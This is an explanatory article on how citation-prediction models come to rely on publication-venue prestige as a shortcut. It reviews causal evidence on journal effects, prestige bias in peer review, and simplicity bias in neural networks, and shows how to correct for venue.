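# Venue prestige as a shortcut in predictive models, and how to remove it

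## What is a shortcut, and why does publication venue invite one?

Citation prediction means estimating how often later papers will cite a given scientific paper. Statistical models for it have existed for well over a decade, and many use the paper's venue, the journal or conference that published it, as an input. Venue improves predictions because papers in prestigious venues receive more citations on average. Researchers measure a venue's prestige by its ranking tier or by the average citations of its papers. A model that relies on prestige can do well on past papers but misjudge new ones once the relationship between prestige and citations changes. Machine-learning researchers call such a feature a shortcut.

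### Predicting citations on the day of publication

A demanding version of the task is to predict, on the day a paper appears, how many citations it will have five years later. *From Newborn to Impact* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) attempts this with computer-science papers, training on those from 2010 to 2018 and testing on those from 2020. Its five-year count starts in the second year after publication. *LLM4Impact* (Cao, Flicke and colleagues, 2026) uses two million papers, three quarters of them tagged as medicine, and predicts total citations at the end of each of the first five years. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) predicts citations over only the first 12 months, for papers on AI.

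A forecaster who could wait would use early citations. *Enhancing the prediction of publications' long-term impact using early citations* (2025) reports that a 2024 method based on them beat four competing methods in most cases. On publication day, however, every paper has zero citations, so citation counts can't be used to distinguish between papers. A short wait hardly helps, because other researchers must first write and publish papers that cite the new one. In Cao and colleagues' data, the median paper had no citations after five months and five citations after five years.

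Citation counts are also long-tailed, meaning that most papers get few citations and a handful get very many. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) reports that papers at BRACIS, a Brazilian conference on intelligent systems, have a mean of 6.5 citations and a median of 2, and that the top 1% hold 27% of the total. In *StatCite* (2026), a data set of statistics journals, about 20% of the articles receive about 80% of the citations among the journals' papers. One paper can shift the average of a large sample. Lu and colleagues sampled roughly 12,000 papers with a mean of 450 citations, and the most cited paper, with 194,890, contributed about 16 of the 450.

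Traag (2022), in *Citation models and research evaluation*, reviews decades of such measurements and concludes that citation counts are roughly lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The reason is less clear. Under cumulative advantage, which Derek de Solla Price modelled in 1976, new papers cite earlier ones in proportion to the citations those already have, so early luck compounds. Another possible explanation is that papers attract citations at different rates from the start, and that these rates are themselves skewed. In either case, modellers should predict log(1 + citations) instead of the raw count, adding the 1 so that the logarithm is defined for papers with no citations.

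On the first day, the remaining inputs are the text, the reference list, the authors, their affiliations and the venue. An explicit correlate is a recorded field, such as venue, author reputation or affiliation, that is correlated with the outcome and that the model can use directly. An implicit factor is a property of the work, such as clarity, novelty or reproducibility, that a person or model must infer.

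Lu and colleagues' features take different amounts of effort to obtain. For venue prestige, their software looks up the venue in two published computer-science rankings and returns a score from 1 to 5. For text quality, a language model compares the title and abstract with those of award-winning papers and gives a rating. For reproducibility, the software searches the paper for a link to a code repository and checks that the repository contains code or data. The reproducibility score is rough, since a result can fail to replicate even when its code is public.

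Text alone carries a good deal of information. Li and Jacobson (2026), in *MIRAI*, predicted five-year citations of preprints from title, abstract and date, and for papers from 2021 the predicted and true orders had a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match. But venue is an easy signal to use, and *Enhancing the prediction of publications' long-term impact using early citations* notes that models often predict better when they include a journal's impact factor, its average citations per recent article. Cao and colleagues altered one item at a time in the records of 20 computer-science papers. Changing the venue had the largest effect on the predictions of the models they compared, and changing the authors had a far smaller one, though 20 papers from one field are a small base for a general claim. Their database also held venue for only 46.1% of papers, against 99.5% for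 authors and 7.7% for institutions.

Author reputation could become a shortcut in the same way. Miura and Sakata (2025), in *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite*, found that five-year citations are spread more unequally among preprints than among articles in comparable journals, and that researchers with highly cited journal articles have an even larger citation lead over their peers in preprints. A model of preprints has no journal name to use, but it could use a well-known author's name if its input includes the author list.

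### Shortcuts, leakage and overfitting

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The training procedure looks for the version of the model with the smallest average error over the training examples:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the information about paper i, f(xᵢ) the model's prediction, yᵢ the true outcome, and ℓ the error on that one paper. The average error does not depend on why an input predicts the outcome. Suppose a model's only input is whether a paper appeared in a top venue, and that papers in top venues typically reach 30 citations and all others 4. The model then minimizes its average error by predicting about 30 citations for every top-venue paper and about 4 for every other paper, whatever the papers contain.

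Distribution shift is a difference between the data that trained a model and the data on which people use it. Some shifts leave the venue rule accurate. If a database adds thousands of papers from minor venues, and these also typically reach 4 citations, the prediction of 4 is still about right. But if a top conference triples its intake and its typical paper now reaches only 10 citations, the model still predicts 30, which is about three times too high. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but whose link with the outcome changes when people use the model.

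Shifts of some kind are common in this field. The average error of Cao and colleagues' model, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.710 on papers from the years it had trained on (2005 to 2017) and 0.786 on papers from 2018 to 2020. Li and Jacobson found that accuracy declined for papers from 2020 onwards and attributed this to the growing share of computer science among preprints. Neither result can be attributed specifically to venue, which Li and Jacobson's model does not use as an input.

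The general notion of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which brought together failures that researchers had described under many names. In one of its examples, a network recognises cows by the grass around them and fails when the cow stands on a beach. In another, a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. It did reasonably well until it was given scans from new hospitals. A model that recognises the journal and returns the journal's usual citation count works the same way.

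Geirhos and colleagues also showed how to tell a shortcut from overfitting, in which a model fits accidental patterns in its training examples. They trained a small network to separate pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, so it had not merely memorised its examples, but it fell to random guessing when the shapes changed corners. Most benchmarks use fresh data of the same kind as the training data, which exposes overfitting but misses shortcuts, because a shortcut fails only when the pattern it relies on changes. The later survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that a misleading correlation can even be perfect in the training data, so that no training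 example contradicts it.

Target leakage is a different fault, in which a model trains on information that will not exist at the time of prediction. An author's citation total, copied from a database today, already includes the citations that the paper went on to receive. To prevent this, Ajith and colleagues freeze every author's publication count, citation count and h-index (a combined measure of output and citations) at the date of the paper, and Cao and colleagues cut off the counts of all neighbouring papers at the paper's publication year. A model can legitimately use the journal's name for an article that first appears in a journal, because the name is known that day, but the name is leaked information for a preprint that a journal accepts a year later.

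People would use these predictions in the same conditions where the link may change. Lu and colleagues have in mind assessing research and recommending papers, and Li and Jacobson have in mind filtering literature and allocating resources. If a model's ranking of papers is largely a ranking of venues, an assessor who relies on it will undervalue strong work from lesser-known journals, and a reader who uses it to search the literature will find that work far down the list. Venue cannot help an editor screen submissions, because they are all for the same journal, and a model that depends on venue may have learned little else that distinguishes them. Traag also warns that acting on an indicator can destroy its validity. Once careers depend on a score, researchers change what they write and where they send it.

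### Causal graphs

Whether a link will survive a change depends on what produces it, and small diagrams help distinguish the possibilities. *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* (2023) explains in its primer that a causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. The arrows never form a loop.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other:

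venue ← topic → citations

A fashionable topic may help a paper get into a top conference and bring it citations. In this graph, moving the paper to another venue would not change its citations. *CausalCite* (2023), which estimates how much one paper contributed to the success of another, similarly treats research area as a confounder, because a paper's area affects both which earlier work it cites and how many citations it receives.

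Traag finds that a paper's underlying citation rate can confound the relationship between its past and new citations. Suppose one paper attracts 2 citations a year and another 10, at constant rates. After three years they have 6 and 30, and in the fourth year they gain 2 and 10. Past citations predict new ones perfectly but cause none of them, because the underlying rate produces both. Citation records alone therefore cannot easily establish cumulative advantage, in which existing citations lead to new ones.

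A mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect:

venue → readers → citations

In this graph, moving a paper to another venue would change its citations. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) distinguishes a confounder, which has arrows to both of the other variables, from a mediator, which has one arrow coming in and one going out. Comparing only papers on the same topic removes the distortion from a confounder. But the path through a mediator is part of the cause's total effect (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021), so comparing only papers with equal readership removes the effect the analyst wants to measure.

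For the same papers, the correlation between venue and citations can be part confounding and part effect, as in a graph with the arrows topic → venue, topic → citations and venue → citations. Researchers disagree about how strong the effect of venue on citations is, and correlations alone will not settle such questions. *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* contains two artificial data sets in which a third variable correlates with the outcome at about 0.8. The analyst should adjust for that variable in the data set where it is a common cause, but not in the one where it is a common effect.

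Several remedies for shortcuts also need the idea of propensity, the probability that an example falls in a given condition or is observed at all, given what is known about it. If 3 in 10 papers on some topic appear in top venues, and we know only a paper's topic, its propensity for a top venue is 0.3.

### Error measures

Two invented papers are enough to show how researchers score predictions.

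| | Venue | True citations | Predicted citations | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | top | 1 | 3 | 0.69 |
| Paper B | other | 99 | 24 | 1.39 |

The log error is the absolute difference between log(1 + predicted) and log(1 + true), using natural logarithms. For paper A it is log 4 − log 2 = 0.69, and for paper B it is log 100 − log 25 = 1.39. A log error of 0.69 means the prediction is off by a factor of two after adding 1 to both counts. In raw citations the errors would be 2 and 75, so paper A's error would count for very little.

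**Mean absolute log error (MALE)** is the plain average of the log errors, here (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04.

**Root mean squared log error (RMSLE)** is the square root of the average squared log error, here 1.10. Squaring gives large misses more weight. Cao and colleagues call this quantity RMSE in logarithmic space. They calculate it for each of the five years and report the average.

**Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG)** scores the top of a ranking. Lu and colleagues divide each paper's true citations by log₂(position + 1), add up the results, and divide the total by the total for the ideal order. The predictions in the table correctly put paper B first, so NDCG is 1 even though both predictions are poor. In the reverse order, the total would be 1 + 99/1.58 = 63.5 against an ideal 99.6, for a score of 0.64. If only the first place counted, the score for that reverse order would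 be 0.01. In NDCG@20, for example, the first 20 places count. Cao and colleagues use a different formula, which reduces the advantage of very highly cited papers. They also rank a whole test set of several hundred thousand papers at once, whereas Lu and colleagues rank papers from a single year, so the two groups' NDCG figures are not comparable.

**Worst-group error** is the average error within the group where the model does worst. If we put papers from top venues in one group and all others in a second, the worst-group error in the table is 1.39, the error on paper B. Lu and colleagues group papers by venue tier in this way to train BA-Cite, their system for reducing the influence of venue. They square the log errors, which would make the figure 1.92. The measure matters most when the groups differ in size. With 95 papers like A and 5 like B, the mean absolute log error falls to 0.73,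 but the worst-group error stays at 1.39.

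## Is venue prestige a spurious signal or a real cause?

Venue's causal role depends on the outcome a model predicts. For citations, venue is partly a cause, because a well-known journal can bring a paper more readers. Venue cannot make a finding true once the experiment is over, so it is informative about quality or replicability only if editors and reviewers selected papers with those properties. If the outcome is a reviewer's score, seeing a famous name may have led the reviewer to score the paper higher, and a model trained on such scores learns to treat prestige as part of what makes a paper good.

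### Citations before and after publication

Papers in prestigious journals may receive more citations because the journals pick papers that would have attracted citations anywhere, or because publication there itself adds citations. *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations* (Traag, 2021) uses preprints to separate these two effects. Physicists and mathematicians often post a paper on arXiv, a free online archive, months before a journal publishes it. Traag assumes that citations in those months reflect the paper's topic, content and authors' reputation, and do not depend on which journal will later publish it. If the citation rate changes after publication by more than the paper's age would explain, the journal is the likely cause.

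Traag collected 1,341,016 arXiv preprints and identified a published version for 727,186 of them (54%). Of those, 664,741 were in the citation database Scopus, and Traag used its reference lists to find citations to both versions, dated to the day. Traag analysed each field and each year from 2000 to 2016 separately, using only the 258 journals with at least 20 papers that had spent 30 days or more as preprints. Only 156,528 citations came before publication, compared with 15,939,887 afterwards.

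A plain comparison of the two periods would mislead, because papers that attract citations quickly may also get through review faster, and because interest in any paper fades with age. The model allows for both. It treats the number of citations that paper i receives on day t as a random count with the average

λᵢ(t) · fᵢ(t) · (m + Cᵢ(t−1))

Here Cᵢ(t−1) is the number of citations so far, so early citations lead to later ones. The constant m, which Traag set to 30, lets a paper with no citations get started, and fᵢ(t) shrinks as the paper ages. The remaining term is the citation rate:

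λᵢ(t) = φᵢ before publication
λᵢ(t) = φᵢ · θⱼ after publication in journal j

Each paper has a latent citation rate φᵢ, and each journal has a multiplier θⱼ, which equals 1 if the journal has no effect. If prestigious journals merely selected well, their papers would have high latent rates, but their multipliers would be no higher than those of other journals.

For papers on condensed matter published in 2016, the 95% credible interval for the multiplier was 6.0 to 9.9 for *Nature* and 7.5 to 12.0 for *Science*. If the model is right, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. Traag illustrates the effect with a *Nature* paper that received about 200 citations. It would have received fewer than 10 on arXiv alone and almost 350 in *Science*.

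This example approximates a paper's long-run citation total as m(e^(φθ) − 1), with m = 30. A total of 200 requires φθ to be about 2.04. Dividing by a multiplier of 8 leaves a latent rate of 0.255, and 30(e^0.255 − 1) is about 9 citations. An eightfold difference in the rate produces a more than twentyfold difference in the total because early citations help bring in others. The two ends of the *Nature* interval would give about 12 and 7 citations, so "fewer than 10" is a central estimate, not a firm ceiling.

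These multipliers compare a journal with no journal. They show an effect of prestige only if they rise with a journal's impact, which Traag measures by average citations per paper over five years. Across fields and years, impact has an average correlation of 0.45 with the multiplier and 0.54 with the typical latent rate, so both explanations are partly right. In condensed matter in 2016, for example, the typical latent rate was 0.15 to 0.17 in *Physical Review Letters* but only 0.013 to 0.027 in the lower-impact *Europhysics Letters*.

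The averages conceal large differences:

| | Correlation of impact with the multiplier | Correlation of impact with the latent rate |
|---|---|---|
| High energy physics, 2002 | 0.063 | 0.72 |
| Astrophysics, 2012 | 0.79 | 0.050 |

Prestige was associated almost entirely with selection in the first case and with the effect of publication in the second. In both fields, its link with the multiplier has strengthened over the years, while its link with the latent rate has weakened. Venue can therefore cause citations and still act as a shortcut in a predictive model.

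The study has several limits. Its papers come mostly from physics and mathematics. Its model gives every paper in a journal the same multiplier, although Traag suggests that junior authors may gain more from a famous journal than well-known authors do. It counts references only from published articles, and adding those from preprints would probably raise the early counts and lower the multipliers. Only about 1% of citations come before publication, so the results also depend on how quickly interest is assumed to fade. Traag assumed roughly three years, and assuming days instead would make latent rates too low and multipliers too high. Peer review may also have improved the papers, though Traag considers this unlikely to explain much, since published versions usually differ little from their preprints.

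### The same paper in two journals

Two journals sometimes publish the same paper, so the citations to each copy can be compared without a model of how citations grow. In *The impact factor's Matthew effect*, Larivière and Gingras (2009) searched a large citation database for pairs of papers with the same title, first author and number of references. (The Matthew effect is the sociologist Robert Merton's term for recognition going to those who already have it.) They found 4,532 pairs published in journals with different impact factors.

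The version in the higher-impact journal received 11.9 citations on average, and its twin received 6.33. The higher-impact version had more citations in 1,977 pairs, fewer in 1,006, and the same number in 1,549, mostly because neither version had any.

The gap varied by discipline. In physics the averages were 10.02 and 3.57, and in clinical medicine 21.46 and 12.08. In chemistry they were much closer, at 5.90 and 5.19. Mathematics had almost no gap (5.00 and 5.05), but it had only 74 pairs.

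Duplicates are unusual papers. *On the prevalence and scientific impact of duplicate publications* (2009), by the same two authors, found that duplicates make up about one paper in 2,000, mostly appear in journals of below-average impact, and receive fewer citations than other papers. The journals in the experiment had average impact factors of 1.11 and 0.47, so we can learn little from it about the most famous journals. A researcher also needs to cite only one of the two versions, so some citations to the version in the higher-impact journal would otherwise have gone to the other. The ratio of nearly two to one therefore probably overstates what a single paper would gain by moving to a higher-impact journal.

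The evidence is weaker for conferences, where computer scientists publish much of their work. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, compared natural language processing papers at general machine-learning conferences with those at the field's own conferences. Software matched each paper from a general conference to the three papers from the same year with the most similar titles and abstracts. The papers at general conferences received about 75% more citations. The gap was 118% when Jurgens compared papers by the same author, so prominent authors' preference for those conferences is not the only reason for it. But similar abstracts can describe work of different quality, and authors may send their best work to the general conferences. Jurgens does not claim that moving a paper there would raise its citations.

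A venue could raise citations by making papers more visible. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) examined people whom journals had invited to review a paper. The invitation told them about the work, and whether they engaged with it depended partly on whether it arrived at a weekend, which is close to chance. Those who saw the invitation later cited the corresponding author 0.021 to 0.029 more times a year. That is one extra citation a year for every 35 to 47 people, a small effect that a journal with thousands of readers could multiply. Traag suggests that researchers may also choose to cite an article from a famous journal over an equally suitable one from elsewhere, but Traag's data cannot separate the two mechanisms. If readers find papers by search instead of browsing journals, the advantage in visibility should shrink, but the preference for famous journals might not.

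*Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (2024) reports that early citations predict later ones much better than venue does, and that the effect of venue is small and inconsistent across four publication years. These findings are consistent with venue having a causal effect on citations, because early citations are partly a mediator and already include whatever the venue has contributed by then.

### Quality and replicability

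Editors decide on a paper after its authors have done most of the work. Reviewers may ask for corrections or another experiment, but acceptance is mainly selection, so causation runs from merit to venue. A journal's name therefore summarises the judgement of an editor and a few reviewers.

That judgement is noisy. *The Assessment of Science* (Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki, 2013) compared different experts' ratings of the same published papers to estimate how much of the variation was error. If pre-publication reviewers are about as reliable, and three people have equal influence on the decision, the error variance in their combined judgement would be about 1.2 times the variance in merit, and that judgement would have a correlation of about 0.67 with merit. A model can use such a signal, but it would misjudge many individual papers.

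Checks on specific statistical errors have found no advantage for prestigious journals. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* found no association between a journal's rank and whether its articles used a valid method to compare the sexes. The odds ratio was 1.03, where 1 means no difference, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.49 to 2.18, so a twofold difference in the odds in either direction remains possible. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* found that studies at all levels of impact factor were equally likely to split one data set repeatedly into training and test parts and then wrongly treat the results as independent. Reviewers who miss a technical error may still be good judges of a paper's importance, so neither result rules out that prestigious journals select for quality in a broader sense.

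For replicability, the most direct test would be to repeat studies from high- and low-ranked journals and compare the success rates. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* covers 25 replications, but all the original studies came from journals in the top quarter of the field, so it cannot make this comparison. *A framework for assessing the trustworthiness of scientific research findings* argues that researchers rely too heavily on peer review and journal reputation as stand-ins for direct evidence of trustworthiness. A model that predicts replicability from venue has the same weakness, because it depends on editors having selected for replicability when they may have selected for novelty or broad interest.

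### Prestige in reviewers' scores

Many data sets measure quality by reviewers' scores. If prestige influenced those scores, a model can match them closely and still misjudge the papers' quality, whether the reviewers were people or language models.

One way to look for such an influence is to hide the authors' names from some reviewers. In single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote the paper, and in double-blind review they do not. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, ran both systems side by side at a conference on web search and data mining. They divided the reviewers at random into two pools and assigned each of the 500 papers to two reviewers from each pool, although 47 papers ended up with only three reviews. They then modelled the single-blind reviewers' recommendations:

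log-odds of a positive score = β₀ + β₁ · (quality score from the double-blind reviewers) + β₂ · (1 if the paper has a famous author, otherwise 0) + …

Similar terms covered top universities, top companies and other characteristics. If names had no influence, β₂ should be close to zero. Instead, a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive score by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10. A paper with a 25% chance of a positive score would have about a 35% chance with a famous author and about a 41% chance with an author from a top company.

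*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) showed that this analysis can find bias where there is none. The double-blind scores measure quality only roughly, since the correlation between two such reviewers of the same paper was just 0.38. If papers from top universities are better on average, the university term therefore picks up the part of that difference that the scores miss. In simulations without any bias, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so in at least half of the runs under some conditions. Reviewers had also chosen which papers they wanted to review, and those who could see names favoured top institutions, so the two pools did not receive papers in the same way. The paper concludes that the test cannot establish that the conference's reviewers were biased, not that they were unbiased.

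ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, moved from single-blind to double-blind review in 2018, and Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, compared submissions before and after the change. A linear model found no change in the relationship between author prestige and scores. But when they split the papers into three groups by author prestige, scores had fallen significantly in the top group and had not changed significantly in the other two. Acceptance decisions did not change significantly either, probably because many of the top group's papers were good enough to be accepted anyway. Other things may have changed between the two years, but the same comparison between 2018 and 2019, both double-blind, found no differences.

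Sun and colleagues also found that reviewers disagreed more once they could not see authors' names, apparently because they had been using the names as a common cue. Agreement between reviewers is therefore weak evidence that their scores are accurate, since it can come partly from knowing who the authors are.

Random assignment of names avoids most of these difficulties. *Causal inference with textual data* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Huber and colleagues that assigned more than 3,300 researchers to see the same article with a prominent author, a little-known author or no name. Prominence raised the acceptance rate by as much as sixfold. A similar experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, which varied the authors' country and institution in six disciplines, was inconclusive. Chen and colleagues' own study matched borderline ICLR submissions with similar ratings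 and found that area chairs, who make the final decision, slightly disfavoured those from high-ranking institutions (odds ratio 0.82, confidence interval 0.67 to 1.00). The evidence for an advantage is stronger for famous authors than for famous institutions.

All of these experiments concern authors, because a submitted paper has no venue yet. Experts who rate a paper after publication usually know the journal. Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki analyzed such ratings for 716 biomedical papers from research funded by the Wellcome Trust and 5,811 papers from a recommendation service. For the Wellcome papers, the experts' scores correlated at 0.48 with the journal's impact factor and only 0.36 with each other. Among papers in the larger set with 90 to 110 citations, experts were about ten times as likely to give the top rating when the impact factor was above 20 as when it was below 10.

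Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki conclude that the journal's name sways the experts. Their argument relies on citations to control for merit, but they also estimate that citations measure merit poorly. Two papers with 100 citations each can differ in merit, and the better one may well be in the more selective journal. Stelmakh and colleagues found the same weakness in the conference experiment. The journal's name probably has some influence, but these data cannot establish how much.

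### The dispute over journal metrics

Universities and funders face a similar choice when they assess researchers. DORA's *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment*, which grew out of a meeting of journal editors and publishers in December 2012, recommends against using journal metrics to judge individual articles or scientists. It objects that a few papers receive most of a journal's citations, that impact factors differ by field, that editors can manipulate them, and that the underlying data are not open. DORA says more than 25,000 individuals and organisations have signed it.

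In *Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles*, Waltman and Traag (2017) dispute the first objection. They imagine 200 articles, half of high value and half of low value. Journal A publishes 80 of the high-value articles and 20 of the low-value ones, and journal B publishes the rest. An assessor looking for the high-value articles can pick either everything in journal A or the 100 most cited articles.

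| Share of high-value articles that are highly cited | Share of low-value articles that are highly cited | High-value articles found by picking journal A | High-value articles found by picking the most cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 80 | 90 |
| 70% | 30% | 80 | 70 |

When citations are a noisy measure of an article's value, the journal is a better guide than the article's citation count. Luck can leave a good article with few citations, but it largely averages out over a whole journal. The skew in a journal's citations does not show which guide is better, because luck can also produce skew.

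Waltman and Traag also simulated 2,000 articles and 20 journals, with each article submitted to the most prestigious journal first and moving down after each rejection. The impact factor was a better indicator than citations when peer review was at least moderately accurate and citations were at least moderately noisy. When peer review was very inaccurate, citations were always better. A weighted average of the two was usually better than either alone. In this simulation, a journal has no effect on its papers' citations, but Traag's later study of preprints contradicts this. Waltman and Traag make no recommendation for practice, and they accept that widespread use of the impact factor may do harm even where it is statistically defensible.

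Arabi, Ni and Hutchins (2025) argue against journal metrics in *Most researchers would receive more recognition if assessed by article-level metrics*. They examined the publications of about 50,000 biomedical researchers and defined elite journals as those with an impact factor of at least 15. Many more papers in other journals had citation rates as high as the typical paper in an elite journal. About 65% of researchers would gain recognition if assessors counted such papers instead of papers in elite journals, and fewer than 5% would lose. If publishing in an elite journal adds citations, the papers in other journals reached the same rates without that advantage, which strengthens the argument. But Arabi and colleagues measure influence by citations, and Waltman and Traag question whether citations accurately measure value.

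An independent measure of value would resolve this, and the closest substitute is expert opinion. Waltman and Traag cite an analysis of the United Kingdom's national research assessment in which journal metrics and citations correlated about equally well with the panels' scores. The panels could see where each paper was published, which may have favoured the journal metrics. DORA's objection about skewed citations is therefore weak as a statistical argument, but its objections about manipulation and differences between fields remain. They also apply to predictive models, because a change in editorial policy or field mix can alter what a journal's name indicates.

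### Why dividing by the journal average can backfire

An obvious way to remove the influence of venue is to divide each paper's citations by the average for its journal. Traag warns that this can also remove the signal of merit. Suppose that careful studies get into a journal whose papers average 20 citations, and careless ones into a journal whose papers average 5. Within each journal, citations depend only on how fashionable the topic is. Raw citations then indicate care, because careful papers have four times as many. After division by the journal's average, both groups average 1 and the difference is gone. In this example care affects citations only through the journal:

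care → venue → citations

Venue is thus a mediator. Traag offers this pattern as a hypothesis about real research assessment and cites some supporting evidence. Adams, Gurney and Jackson found in 2008 that citations normalised by journal did not correlate with evaluations of the papers. In Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki's Wellcome data, the correlation between experts' scores and citations fell from 0.38 to 0.15 after they controlled for impact factor. The same drop would occur if the journal had impressed the experts, so it does not show that the lost correlation reflected the papers' merit.

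Traag's multiplier offers a more selective correction, since it removes only what publication added and leaves the latent rate, including the part that editors selected for. Other estimators based on causal graphs have the same aim. What a correction should remove depends on the target:

| Target of the prediction | Causal role of venue | What "removing" venue would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Citations in the venue where the paper appeared | Partly a cause, partly a sign of selection | Ignoring a real effect, which makes forecasts worse for as long as the effect lasts |
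| Citations the paper would receive in another venue | A cause whose size must be estimated | Taking out the journal's multiplier but keeping the paper's latent rate |
| Quality | Mainly a sign of selection, apart from improvements during review | Judging the content directly, and giving up the information in the acceptance decision |
| Replicability | At most a sign of selection, of unknown strength | Using evidence about methods and data instead |
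| Reviewers' scores before publication | None yet, though the prestige of authors may raise the score | Collecting scores from reviewers who cannot see names, since deleting names from the model's input leaves the scores unchanged |
| Experts' ratings after publication | A sign of selection, and possibly a direct influence on the rating | Collecting ratings from experts who cannot see the journal |

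## Why does training favour venue over better evidence?

A model can come to rely on venue for two reasons. First, if venue measures a paper's merit more accurately than anything the model can extract from the text, relying on venue gives the smallest average error as long as the data stay the same. Even a perfect learner would rely on it for this reason. Second, neural networks tend to learn simple, easily extracted features first, and once those features account for most of the training examples, little error remains from which to learn anything else. This makes a network rely on venue more than the data justify.

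### Venue as the cleaner measurement

Suppose every paper has a merit Q, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across papers. The model has two imperfect measurements of it:

V = Q + noise of variance 0.5 (venue)
T = Q + noise of variance 2 (text)

The two noises are independent of each other and of merit. The model predicts aV + bT, and training chooses the weights a and b that minimise the average squared error. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

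1.5a + b = 1
a + 3b = 1

Here 1.5 and 3 are the variances of V and T, and the other coefficients are covariances, all equal to 1. The solution is a = 4/7 = 0.571 and b = 1/7 = 0.143. Venue gets four times the weight of text because its noise has a quarter of the variance. The average squared error is 2/7 = 0.286.

Now suppose that journals change how they select papers. Venue scores keep their variance of 1.5 but no longer have any connection with merit. The model's error on a paper is now

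Q − (4/7)V − (1/7)T = (6/7)Q − (4/7)V − (1/7)(text noise)

These three terms are independent, so their variances add to 36/49 + 24/49 + 2/49 = 62/49 ≈ 1.265. A forecaster who ignored all the evidence and always guessed the average would have an error of 1.

| Predictor | Weight on venue | Weight on text | Error while venue tracks merit | Error once venue is independent of merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
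| Venue and text | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.286 | 1.265 |
| Venue only | 0.667 | 0 | 0.333 | 1.667 |
| Text only | 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Always the average | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the original data, adding text to venue lowers the error only from 0.333 to 0.286, so a developer who tests on similar papers has little reason to improve how the model processes text. This hurts papers whose venue misrepresents them. If a paper has merit 2, a text score of 2 and a venue score of −1, the model using both scores predicts −0.29, slightly below average, while the text-only model predicts 0.67.

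Relying on venue still improves predictions after a small drop in the correlation between venue and merit. The correlation starts at 0.82, and the model that uses both venue and text beats the text-only model until the correlation falls to about 0.50. The combined model does worse than guessing the average only when the correlation is below about 0.22.

The example also treats venue as more accurate than the evidence suggests. Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki's estimates implied that the combined judgement of three reviewers has an error variance of about 1.2, not the 0.5 used in the example. With that figure, the weights are 0.357 on venue and 0.214 on text, and the error after the shift is 0.99. Measuring the text more accurately would also help. If the text measure were as accurate as venue in the original example, each would get a weight of 0.4, and the error after the shift would be 0.68.

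Venue can be a relatively clean measurement because it combines several influences that are hard to measure separately. Lu and colleagues point out that top computer-science venues concentrate popular topics, attract well-known researchers and publish more papers with open code. Citations still vary widely among papers in the same tier, so a venue score is much more informative about the average paper than about any particular one.

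### Simple and available features

Evidence about how networks learn comes mostly from images and artificial data, where experimenters control how well each feature predicts the answer. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half identified the class. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. Shuffling the photographs between examples had no effect on their predictions, even though a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

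Another of their experiments is closer to the case of venue, because the simple feature was also the less accurate one. It predicted the class 95% of the time. The other features predicted it perfectly, but to use one of them a network had to learn seven alternating bands of values. The networks reached about 95% accuracy, which fell to chance when the experimenters shuffled the simple feature. When the experimenters removed that feature, the same networks learned the complex ones from the same number of examples and reached 100%, so they had not lacked data or capacity before. Shah and colleagues call this preference simplicity bias, and found that averaging several networks did not remove it.

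Later work found limits to this result. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the digits and photographs, treated the top-ranked components of a network's weights as its most important features, and found networks that do use the photographs. The training algorithm also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, with Muon, a newer one that learns features at more equal rates. Both were used to recognise digits in images containing a misleading pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

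*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the answer, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. To separate the learner's contribution from the statistical one, the paper measures how much a trained network relies on the shortcut and subtracts how much the statistically optimal classifier would. In the linear example above, this difference would be zero, because the model puts exactly the optimal weight on venue.

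In their artificial data, the better feature predicted the class 90% of the time. The experimenters made the weaker feature more available by multiplying its scale. With a large enough scale, networks relied mainly on the weaker feature. Linear models showed little of this bias, a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and adding layers increased it. For a simple nonlinear network, Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule: the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product

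scale × distance between the two class averages

A feature that separates the classes half as well as another can still dominate the network's predictions if its scale is three times as large. Encoding the better feature through several nonlinear transformations, which the network had to undo, also increased the bias toward the weaker one.

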